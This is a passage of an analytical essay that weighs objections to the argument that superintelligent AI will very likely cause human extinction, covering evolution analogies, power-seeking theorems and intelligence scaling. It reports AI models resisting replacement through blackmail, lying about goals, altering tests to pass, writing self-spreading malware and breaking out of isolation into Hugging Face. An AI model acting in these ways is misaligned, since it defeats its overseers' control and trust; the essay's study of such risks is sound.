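# Objections to the argument that advanced AI will very likely cause catastrophe

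## What is the pessimistic argument, and what are the main objections to it?

The pessimistic argument is that if anyone builds an AI system far more capable than people, using anything like today's methods, human extinction or a permanent loss of control will very likely follow. Its defenders, the pessimists, include some AI researchers and writers, and opponents often call them doomers. Critics of the argument range from people who think the danger is imaginary to people who work on reducing it.

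A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers, or people at large, intend. A system whose goals don't match those intentions is called misaligned. No superintelligence exists yet, so nobody can test the argument directly, and much of the dispute is about how much can be inferred about superintelligence from today's systems.

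The best-known defenders of the pessimistic argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is the oldest organisation devoted to AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) literally.

### The argument in five steps

1. People can build superintelligence. Human ability is not a ceiling, as MIRI puts it in *The Problem*, its own statement of the case. This step needs no date. If progress stalls short of superintelligence, the rest of the argument has nothing to apply to, as Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out.

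2. Developers cannot choose the goals of the systems they train. A present-day model consists of billions of numbers, its weights, which start out random. In training, software compares the model's outputs with the right answers and adjusts each weight slightly, billions of times over, until the outputs are reliably good. Nobody designs the mechanism that results, and nobody can read a goal off the numbers. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) likens the process to giving a plant water and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. Training rewards behaviour that looks right during training, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue, by analogy with evolution, that the drives behind the behaviour may be something quite different.

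3. Those goals will almost surely conflict with human survival. Malice has no part in this. Most people wish orangutans well and destroy their forests anyway, because they want the land. Energy, materials and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would seek them; the term for this claim is instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a tiny fraction of the goals training might produce would keep people alive and well under all circumstances. A system with any of the others would have uses for the resources that people live on.

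4. A system that capable would win the conflict. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human player, and nobody can predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares call the outcome an easy call and the details hard calls. (A forecast of how a process ends that leaves the path open is an endpoint prediction.) They doubt that humanity would need to face a superintelligence to lose. In their view many copies of a system about as able as a moderately brilliant human, thinking fast and without rest towards one goal, would be enough.

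5. Alignment must therefore work the first time it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment impossible, and Adler stresses the point because readers tend to assume they do. Engineers usually get a hard thing right by failing and trying again. If the thing that fails can defeat humanity, there is no second attempt, and practice on weaker systems helps only so far as its lessons carry over to stronger ones.

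The conclusion is conjunctive, meaning that it needs all five steps, whereas a disjunctive conclusion would need only one of several conditions to hold. Reviewers often lay the argument out more briefly. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, reduces it to three claims: superhuman systems are coming, they will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to ensure that they use it well. This version omits the fifth step, which is important because a reader could grant the other four and still expect people to notice each failure and repair it. Pessimists have to show that the warning signs, meaning visible failures or smaller harms that could prompt correction, will come too late or that people will learn too little from them.

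The conclusion is also conditional on policy. *The Problem* lists among its key points that aggressive enough policy can still avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty among governments to stop the development of more capable AI, with inspections of large collections of computer chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on states that build it anyway.

### How strong a conclusion?

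A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. P(doom) is the informal name for someone's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though people differ on what counts as doom and by when. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really really badly", which has no deadline and covers outcomes other than extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned instead with the chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. If a person puts that chance at 95 per cent and thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that governments prevent anyone from building it, their overall p(doom) is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 per cent, leaving aside other routes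 to disaster.

People who worry about superintelligence defend different conclusions. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the strongest, that catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds it. People at MIRI are reluctant to give a probability, but Scott Alexander, a blogger who has argued with them for years, guesses that theirs is around 95 to 99 per cent.

Alexander himself considers catastrophe a substantial risk. He calls himself a boring moderate with a p(doom) below 25 per cent. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who recently resigned from Google DeepMind, has published a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky and thinks technical alignment work is going better than expected. He still puts his p(doom) at 25 per cent, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

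The weakest conclusion is that the risk is too likely to ignore. This is a claim about what to do, and a fairly small probability is enough to support it because the possible loss is so large. Alexander argues that even if one assumes many delays and obstacles, it is hard to get the chance of the full disaster within ten years below 5 or 10 per cent. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an AI as Normal Technology essay reissued in October 2026, accepts that a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but disputes that anyone has grounds for that estimate.

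The right response depends a good deal on which conclusion one accepts. Alexander's moderates want honest and transparent companies, better research into how AI systems form goals, and a foundation for stronger action later. To MIRI, this is like wearing a hard hat to protect against an asteroid. MIRI has a point if catastrophe is nearly certain, but if the chance is 15 per cent, measures that each remove a little of the risk look much more sensible.

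An objection can refute the strongest conclusion without refuting the other two. The reviewer in Understanding AI expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, with rival companies a few months behind. People facing a rogue system could then get help from other AI systems, so the best AI would be up against humans advised by the second-best. Suppose this persuades a reader that humans would have an 80 per cent chance of winning, but the reader still sees a 95 per cent chance that the leading system is misaligned and hostile in effect. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. In this illustrative case, catastrophe is no longer nearly certain, but the risk is still substantial.

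To bring the result under 1 per cent by this route alone, the reader would need to be about 99 per cent sure that the defence would hold. The reviewer does not claim nearly that much confidence, and concedes that it is hard to be sure while no superintelligent systems exist. Reasonable doubt about one premise is enough to defeat a claim of near-certainty, but dismissing the risk requires confidence that a premise is false.

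### Three charges against it

Critics dispute the individual steps, above all those about AI's goals and power. They also bring three broader charges against the way pessimists reason.

The determinism charge is that pessimists treat the outcome as fixed whatever people do. The reviewer in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* says Yudkowsky and Soares believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. The first claim is a misreading, since Yudkowsky and Soares campaign to stop the research, which would make no sense if they thought it had to succeed. The second is closer to their view, since the abstract of their book describes a "near-inevitable conflict" between humans and AI. A critic may fairly ask why people who have built such a system should have no further chance to change the result.

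The overconfidence objection is that pessimists assign too high a probability to catastrophe if AI development continues. Someone can make this mistake while believing that humanity is entirely free to stop. The reviewer for Lawfare thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis is unproven because it depends on open questions that they do not settle and perhaps cannot: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. AI as Normal Technology makes a broader objection, that no validated method supports any of these probabilities. If the lack of a method rules out an estimate of 95 per cent, it also rules out one of 0.1 per cent, so this objection applies to optimists as well as pessimists.

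Finally, critics suspect that scenarios persuade people where evidence is lacking. A scenario is a concrete, step-by-step story of how events could unfold, such as *AI 2027* or the story of an AI named Sable in the middle of the 2025 book. The Reason reviewer complains of "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Even if this objection succeeds, it shows only that the believer lacks good grounds, since a belief taken from a story may still be true. People who accept the risk also criticize these stories. Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* and considers the risk real, finds the Sable story needlessly dramatic and thinks it relies on an invented technical advance that happens to suit its authors' expectations.

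### From Bostrom to Coxon

Warnings of this kind predate current AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and books by Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Darren McKee followed in 2017, 2019 and 2023. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google and began speaking publicly about the dangers.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on 16 September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. Reviews were mixed. Tom Whipple of The Times found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, called the authors earnest but mistaken and said they had no scientific case for their claims. Jacob Aron of New Scientist thought the argument fatally flawed and the effort better spent on problems such as climate change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic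 about the present approach to AI, wrote in The Times Literary Supplement that things were worrying, but much less so than the book suggested. Steven Levy of Wired found the scenarios too bizarre to believe but admitted he could not be sure they were wrong. Marcus and Levy were rejecting the book's near-certainty, while Becker and Aron rejected much more of its argument.

The argument reached a far larger public a year later. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal sees the episode as a small version of what pessimists describe, in which agents pursue a task single-mindedly and without malice. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining,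 the first stage of training a language model. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

One of Jacob Coxon's posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of talking up the company. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared the effect of the race as pressure grew. He also said on CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

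Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct, gave his figure of more than 10 per cent within the next decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. When asked about the estimate on the BBC, Hinton called it "not unreasonable", but he also said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026) endorses that remark in *The problem with P(doom)*.

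Some of the coverage misreported these claims. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) attributes a forecast of more than 10 per cent by the next football World Cup to a whistleblower at Anthropic. This combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. Coxon gave a date but no number in the posts that started the dispute, and Hubinger's number was for the decade ending in about 2036.

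Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do any time soon, but found his account of thinking inside the companies plausible and disturbing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agreed that the warnings deserved attention but dismissed the probabilities as closer to late-night student talk than to estimates. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argued in the New York Times that apocalyptic language among AI researchers reflects the subculture many of them come from and is no sign that they have seen evidence others lack. Singal replied that the oddness of a subculture is no reason to discount what its members claim.

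In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball objects to the terms of the whole debate. He argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of AI as a destroyer, along with the idea that technical advance is close to a law of nature. He thinks the real counter-argument is about this framing and has little to do with probabilities. He treats Coxon, Hubinger and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares as making the same argument. They do share a fear, but Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is a claim of substantial risk, and showing that Yudkowsky and Soares are far too certain does not answer it.

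## Are the premises about AI's goals and power well supported?

The pessimistic argument depends on the claims that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival and that it could achieve them against human opposition. The evidence for both claims is indirect. The evidence about goals comes mainly from an analogy with evolution and from the misbehaviour of current models.

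### What evolution suggests about training

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, but people did not evolve a direct desire to spread their genes. They want sweet food, sex, friendship and status, and in the conditions their ancestors lived in, those desires usually led to children. Then people invented contraception, and birth rates in rich countries fell steeply.

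Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI training. A model's weights are usually adjusted by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's errors. They think this will leave a model with wants that coincide with good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour once the model has more options. They go further and call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

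Small networks sometimes learn to pursue a different goal from the one researchers intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right. When they moved the cheese, the network still tended to head for the top right. Finding the cheese and going to the top right had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing in training could favour the goal the researchers wanted.

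Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think the comparison with evolution is a bad one. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and wrote the essay to answer critics who tell them their work will destroy the world. They argue that evolution can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life, so evolution has only coarse control over any particular motive. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network that produces the behaviour, which they say makes it much more like the learning inside one person's brain. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

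The strength of this objection depends partly on how much of human nature people learn. CuriousApe11 (2023) asked about the analogy in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The researcher Steven Byrnes replied that evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm, which fills in the details within each lifetime. If so, the genome corresponds to the training method, not the trained network, as Barnett and colleagues say. Byrnes contrasted this view with a school of thought that gives lifetime learning a smaller role. He named the psychologist Steven Pinker as a member of that school and placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to it. Pinker's view of psychology fits the evolution analogy better than Byrnes's does, even though Pinker is now among the best-known critics of AI pessimism.

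Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated the point about the genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of their book's online supplement, they accept the difference but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that natural selection had only about 750 megabytes of DNA to work with, which left no room for a complete guide to when lying is advantageous. Early humans needed to look like good friends before they were clever enough to know when betrayal was safe, and the simplest way for a handful of genes to achieve this was to make them actually be good friends. Gradient descent can encode enormous numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need of that simple solution and can produce the appearance of friendship without the friendship.

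The answer is clever, but it weakens their analogy with natural selection. They offer the account of human friendliness as a suspicion, and they acknowledge that biologists are still exploring guesses about how it evolved. And if gradient descent differs this much from natural selection, the history of human desires is weak evidence of how often gradient descent will go wrong. The analogy would then show only that an optimising process can produce creatures with unintended wants, which hardly anyone disputes.

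The objection of Barnett and colleagues also has a gap. Fine control over parameters helps developers correct behaviour they can observe, but it doesn't help when that behaviour fits two goals equally well, as in the maze. S.K., who answered the essay on LessWrong, adds that even upbringing is less reliable than the lending example suggests, since many people in societies that condemn extramarital sex learn the rule and still break it.

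The obvious fix for the maze is to move the cheese around during training, and AI developers can do the equivalent because they choose both the data and the reward. This makes them more like dog breeders than natural selection, and breeders have got much of what they wanted from dogs. But developers can only train on situations they can stage, and they can't safely stage one in which a model really could overthrow humanity. Whether they will get more than one attempt at that situation is disputed separately. The evolution analogy and the maze make it reasonable to expect unintended goals, but they don't show that nearly all such goals would be lethal.

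### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Barnett and colleagues complain that the book's main chapter on misalignment contains effectively no research on real models. Yudkowsky and Soares put more of that evidence online. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they list six cases which, they say, look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, lied about its goals in tests, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic believed that the version it released behaved roughly like other models already in use.
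2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine models out of ten showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks. Sometimes it simply returned the values that the tests expected, and sometimes it altered the tests. One user caught it cheating, received an apology, and found it cheating again in places that were harder to spot.
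4. Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself MechaHitler.
5. ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
6. Chatbots fed some users' delusions, with psychosis and suicide among the reported results.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the last case particular attention. A chatbot asked in the abstract whether it should encourage a psychotic person's delusions will say that doing so is harmful, but some chatbots have encouraged such delusions hours into a conversation. So a model can have accurate knowledge of what a friend would do without acting on it.

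Barnett and colleagues think all six behaviours on the list look human, noting that Hitler, for example, was a real person. They think a theory of "human drives" fits these cases better than a theory of alien drives. They add that the behaviours are rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

S.K. finds this too hasty. The version of Grok's instructions that circulated afterwards told it only that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and few people given that advice would start calling themselves Hitler. GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it. The supplement has other examples that are hard to describe as human. Conversations between models can drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small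 box in misguided attempts to protect them. Barnett and colleagues do not discuss these examples.

More examples probably would not settle whether the drives are human or alien. A model that has learned from human writing will tend to misbehave in ways that humans have written about, whatever mechanism causes the misbehavior. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to an actress who has watched many drunks in a bar and can imitate any of them while sober. They also concede that in mid-2025 it hardly made sense to speak of a model's "preferences", and that its behavior more likely came from a tangle of mechanisms that varied with context. If they are right, the six cases are weak evidence for stable goals of any kind, including alien ones.

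The list does show that developers get behaviour they did not want or ask for, most clearly in the programming case. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that training rewarded code that passed tests, and so produced a drive to pass tests that sometimes outweighed the drive to be honest. Sycophancy probably has a similar origin, since people tend to reward flattery. Yet both failures are easy to understand in hindsight, and many people could have predicted them. That is some evidence against the claim that an AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict.

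Controlled tests are more informative than anecdotes. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes experiments in which researchers gave models harmless business goals at fictional companies, then either told them they would be replaced or changed the company's direction so that it conflicted with the goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer tested blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when there was no other way to avoid replacement or reach the goal. They often did so even when directly ordered not to. Claude also misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which is evidence against the view that the behaviour was a performance for the testers.

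Later evidence is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic ran simulated tests on its own models and OpenAI's. It found concerning behaviour in all of them but considered none egregiously misaligned. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures among leading models working as autonomous agents: they sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Coaching whistleblowers, if it is a fault, looks like too much conscience, so a model can depart from its developer's intentions without being hostile to people in general.

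### Would human-like goals be safe?

Barnett and colleagues argue that AIs' drives are human, and they think this should be reassuring. Yudkowsky and Soares have said they favour enhancing human intelligence, and anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should presumably accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

S.K. replies that, in that case, solving alignment could be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. S.K. also doubts that superintelligent humans and superintelligent AI are comparable, because one such human could not commit genocide and then rebuild civilisation without a large group of others who shared the aim, while AI systems might find it much easier to exchange ideas and agree on a plan.

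Circumstances have always helped keep people decent. Even a ruthless person depends on other people for food, company and protection, and has reason to fear them. An AI that could do without people would lack those restraints, even if its character were no worse than an ordinary person's. It is also less reassuring for murderous characters to be rare among AIs than among people. A society can survive having one murderer among many thousands of citizens because the murderer has only one person's power, but a single AI could have far more.

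Still, human-like goals would probably change the kind of catastrophe to expect. Tyrants generally want subjects, so a superintelligence with a tyrant's desires might keep most people alive but leave them permanently without a say in their future. That would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. The actress comparison is less reassuring, because an AI's apparently human character may be only a role. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that kills someone to stay in character is as lethal as one that kills for deeper reasons.

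It is therefore plausible that a superintelligence trained by methods like today's would have goals that seriously conflict with people's interests. Only someone with unusual faith in current training would call this unlikely. But to be nearly certain of catastrophe, we would need evidence that almost every goal such training might produce is fatal, and the evolution analogy and the six cases do not provide it.

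### Would such a system seek power?

An AI with strange goals could be harmless if it had no use for power. A system whose only goal was to write poems about spirals might do so without harming anyone. Pessimists therefore need a reason to think that such a system would also seek computers, energy and freedom from interference.

Their reason is instrumental convergence, which Bostrom claims applies to superintelligent agents across a wide range of final goals. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) presents this claim alongside his orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal.

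Some critics reject orthogonality, the claim that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory builds in this separation by treating what an agent knows and what it wants as independent variables, and real minds may well not separate the two so neatly. But orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. It is useful against the view that a clever enough AI would have to be good, and it leaves open which goals training would actually produce. So even if critics are right that paperclip maximisers will never exist, that doesn't answer a pessimist who expects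 something subtler.

People use the term "instrumental convergence" for two different claims, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization is the claim that power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals, which is hard to deny. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will seek power. Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, because agents have several goals at once and will not sacrifice all the others for one. Parents could improve a child's chances of getting into a good school by bribing an official, but most don't, partly because they care about honesty and partly because they might be caught.

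Thorstad argues that to get from Goal Realization to catastrophe, pessimists must show that AI agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity to gain power. Pessimists answer that training will not make AI systems care about people in the right way, but this is the premise about goals again. Instrumental convergence therefore can't independently support the argument, because it is dangerous only if the premise about goals is true.

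Several researchers have tried to settle mathematically whether advanced AI would seek power. Alex Turner and colleagues proved the best-known results in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They consider an agent that collects as much reward as it can, and a large set of reward functions that assign different values to outcomes. They define the power of a situation, roughly, as the most total reward the agent could get from there, averaged over all the reward functions.

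For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose among three others, and each of the four outcomes gets a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three other outcomes is worth 3/4 on average, so staying on gives the agent more power. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so three quarters of the reward functions favour staying on. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, the share would be 99 per cent.

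Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems of this kind face five challenges. In the example, rewards come from a random draw that favours no outcome, which is a large assumption because AI developers don't choose rewards at random. If they train a model thoroughly to accept shutdown on request, we can infer little about that model from the fact that most conceivable reward functions favour staying on. The agent in the example also plans perfectly, which no trained network does. Power in this technical sense only means having options open, so seeking it is very different from wanting to rule the world.

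In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what an ideally rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or give it more choices later. He did not find a general bias towards acquiring resources or the other means on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that his results support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe only weakly. The results show that rationality by itself gives little support to the pessimists' case, but Gallow's agents are as idealised as Turner's, so the results don't show that trained systems won't try to acquire resources.

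The most careful defence of the pessimists' view, Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), is only partial. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals has at least some truth, but may not predict much. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether controlling a port gives more power than controlling a newspaper depends on the agent's purpose. Tarsney thinks the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that controls nearly everything has both the port and the newspaper.

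Tarsney's exception is important because a superintelligence is the sort of agent most likely to fall under it. A system that could expect to win would not have to weigh the chance of failure and punishment, as an ordinary schemer does. The evidence makes power-seeking by a superintelligence plausible. It becomes nearly certain only if the system consistently pursues outcomes in the world, gives human interests little weight and has a good chance of succeeding, and the theorems establish none of these conditions.

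### Is intelligence one quantity that can keep rising?

A superintelligence has a good chance of succeeding only if being smarter brings enough power. In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI, and Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that formal debates reward point-scoring and that he still considered most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. Alexander replied, and Pinker (2026) responded in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens with an ending of *AI 2027* in which a superintelligence cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills everyone because people have become an impediment.

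Pinker thinks the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese summary of his September letter. He is right that intelligence doesn't imply such a desire, but pessimists don't claim that it does. They argue that an AI would take control because control would help it get whatever else it wanted.

Pinker's other objection is that pessimists treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is inherently limited by "knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation".

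Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He reminds Pinker that in 2022 Pinker sided with sceptics who doubted that larger models would overcome failures like being unable to add one trophy to two. In 2023, Pinker pointed out that models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Later models handled such problems easily. According to IT之家, Pinker has admitted underestimating what language models could do.

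Alexander also offers statistical evidence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have reported similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI systems, Alexander cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variance in benchmark scores, on subjects from grammar and trivia to software engineering. This means that one number per model can predict most of the differences between models on these tests. The research organisation Epoch similarly combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

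This is good evidence that abilities have risen together so far. It doesn't show, and doesn't need to show, that the models contain a single thing called intelligence. A likely explanation is that larger models with more training data are better at almost everything, and AI companies keep increasing both size and data. The 80 per cent figure describes only differences among existing models, on tests with answers that someone can mark. Abilities that matter a lot in a struggle for power might fall in the remaining fifth of the variance, and the benchmarks may not test some of them at all.

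Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and extended the line from there. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects that this makes sense only if equal steps along the line are equal amounts of intelligence, which nobody has shown. The criticism is fair, and it weakens confident predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. It does much less damage to the idea of superintelligence, since one system can beat another on every test in a list even if no scale measures by how much.

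Alexander makes this point with a 2017 joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. It argues that machines can never be larger than humans because size has many dimensions, and some people are tall and thin while others are short and fat. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Alexander grants that AI models are ahead of people at many tasks and behind at others, but argues that if all their abilities keep rising, even the weakest should eventually pass the human level. He also grants that progress will level off some day, but says nobody has a compelling reason to think this will happen just short of human ability.

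Pinker's point about observation and experiment is better than the rest of his case, and correlated benchmark scores do not refute it. Stockfish, the chess program to which Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence, can find strong moves by calculation alone because chess has fixed rules that it can apply perfectly. Nobody has such rules for human cells, armies or governments, so a system trying to build a new weapon would have to find out how the relevant parts of the world behave. Between discovering nuclear fission in December 1938 and testing a bomb in July 1945, physicists needed years of measurement and some of the largest factories on Earth. Cleverer physicists might have needed fewer experiments, but it's hard to believe they could have needed none.

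How much the need for experiment protects people depends on the route an AI takes to power. In software, an AI can try thousands of attacks in an afternoon, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 needed no laboratory. A chatbot with millions of users also has many chances to learn what persuades people. Work in biology and manufacturing is slower and leaves more traces, though an AI could pay people to do it without telling them its purpose. The need for experiment rules out the omniscient superintelligence that Pinker objects to, but pessimists don't need to assume omniscience. Yudkowsky and Soares think that many fast copies of a moderately brilliant mind would be enough.

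It is plausible that AI will exceed people at nearly all mental tasks, and probably likely if progress continues as it has. It is also plausible that such a system could defeat humanity, but its chances would depend on what it could learn in secret, how quickly it could act and what help people had from other AI systems. High scores on every benchmark would not settle any of these questions. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably say that a superintelligence could win in ways nobody has thought of. But to call its victory nearly certain, they would also need to show that people could not stop it while it was still learning how to win.

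## Does the argument treat the outcome as fixed?

People who accuse pessimists of determinism may have any of three claims in mind:

- Someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides.
- If anyone builds it, catastrophe will follow whatever the builders do.
- No policy can change the result.

Policy would be useless if superintelligence were both inevitable and fatal, but someone can believe one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly the view that building it would be fatal but that people could decide not to. Several of their opponents think that nobody can stop it, but that it need not be fatal.

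### Can people still choose not to build it?

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, so it leaves open whether anyone will build it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* interprets it as saying that life on Earth ends if AI companies succeed at their current plans. The Reason reviewer drops the condition, but then describes what Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do, including criminalising AI research and forbidding anyone to own more than eight state-of-the-art chips without oversight. The reviewer finds this authoritarian and accuses them of offering "stasis and despair". A research ban might well produce stasis, but calling for one is not a sign of despair.

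MIRI's staff have worked out what a ban might look like. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. MIRI staff also included a draft treaty in the online supplement they put together for the 2025 book.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, put numbers on this view in Liron Shapira's interview with him, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. He thinks building superintelligence with current techniques would probably carry a more than 90 per cent chance of disaster, but said "Most of my optimism comes from maybe we won't do that." His overall p(doom) is between 60 and 90 per cent, and he chose 75 when asked for a single number. If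 "more than 90" means 95, this implies about a one-in-five chance that people avoid building it that way, ignoring other routes to disaster.

The reviewers in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* are less optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone can delay superintelligence until its alignment is certain.

Yudkowsky has come closer to fatalism. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a post of April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He called it obvious that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Yet he measured dignity by how much an action improved humanity's odds of survival, which assumes that actions can change those odds. He was also predicting what people would do without claiming that they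 had no choice, much as a doctor can expect a patient to go on smoking without thinking the patient is unable to stop.

### Is building it fatal whatever the builders do?

Yudkowsky and Soares do come close to treating the outcome as fixed for systems built soon with methods like today's. In MIRI's *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, they write that superintelligence will "with high probability" kill everyone "if we proceed on the current trajectory". They also think humanity should build superintelligence someday, once people have taken the time to understand it far better, so in their view the outcome depends on how and when people build it. But their position on near-term systems is about as bleak as critics say, since they expect even a careful company using today's methods to fail.

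In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei accuses pessimists of mistaking an argument about incentives for a proof. The pessimists apply the idea of instrumental convergence to training. They argue that a model that practises many different tasks, such as writing an app or designing a drug, learns a general tendency to seek power and carries it into the real world.

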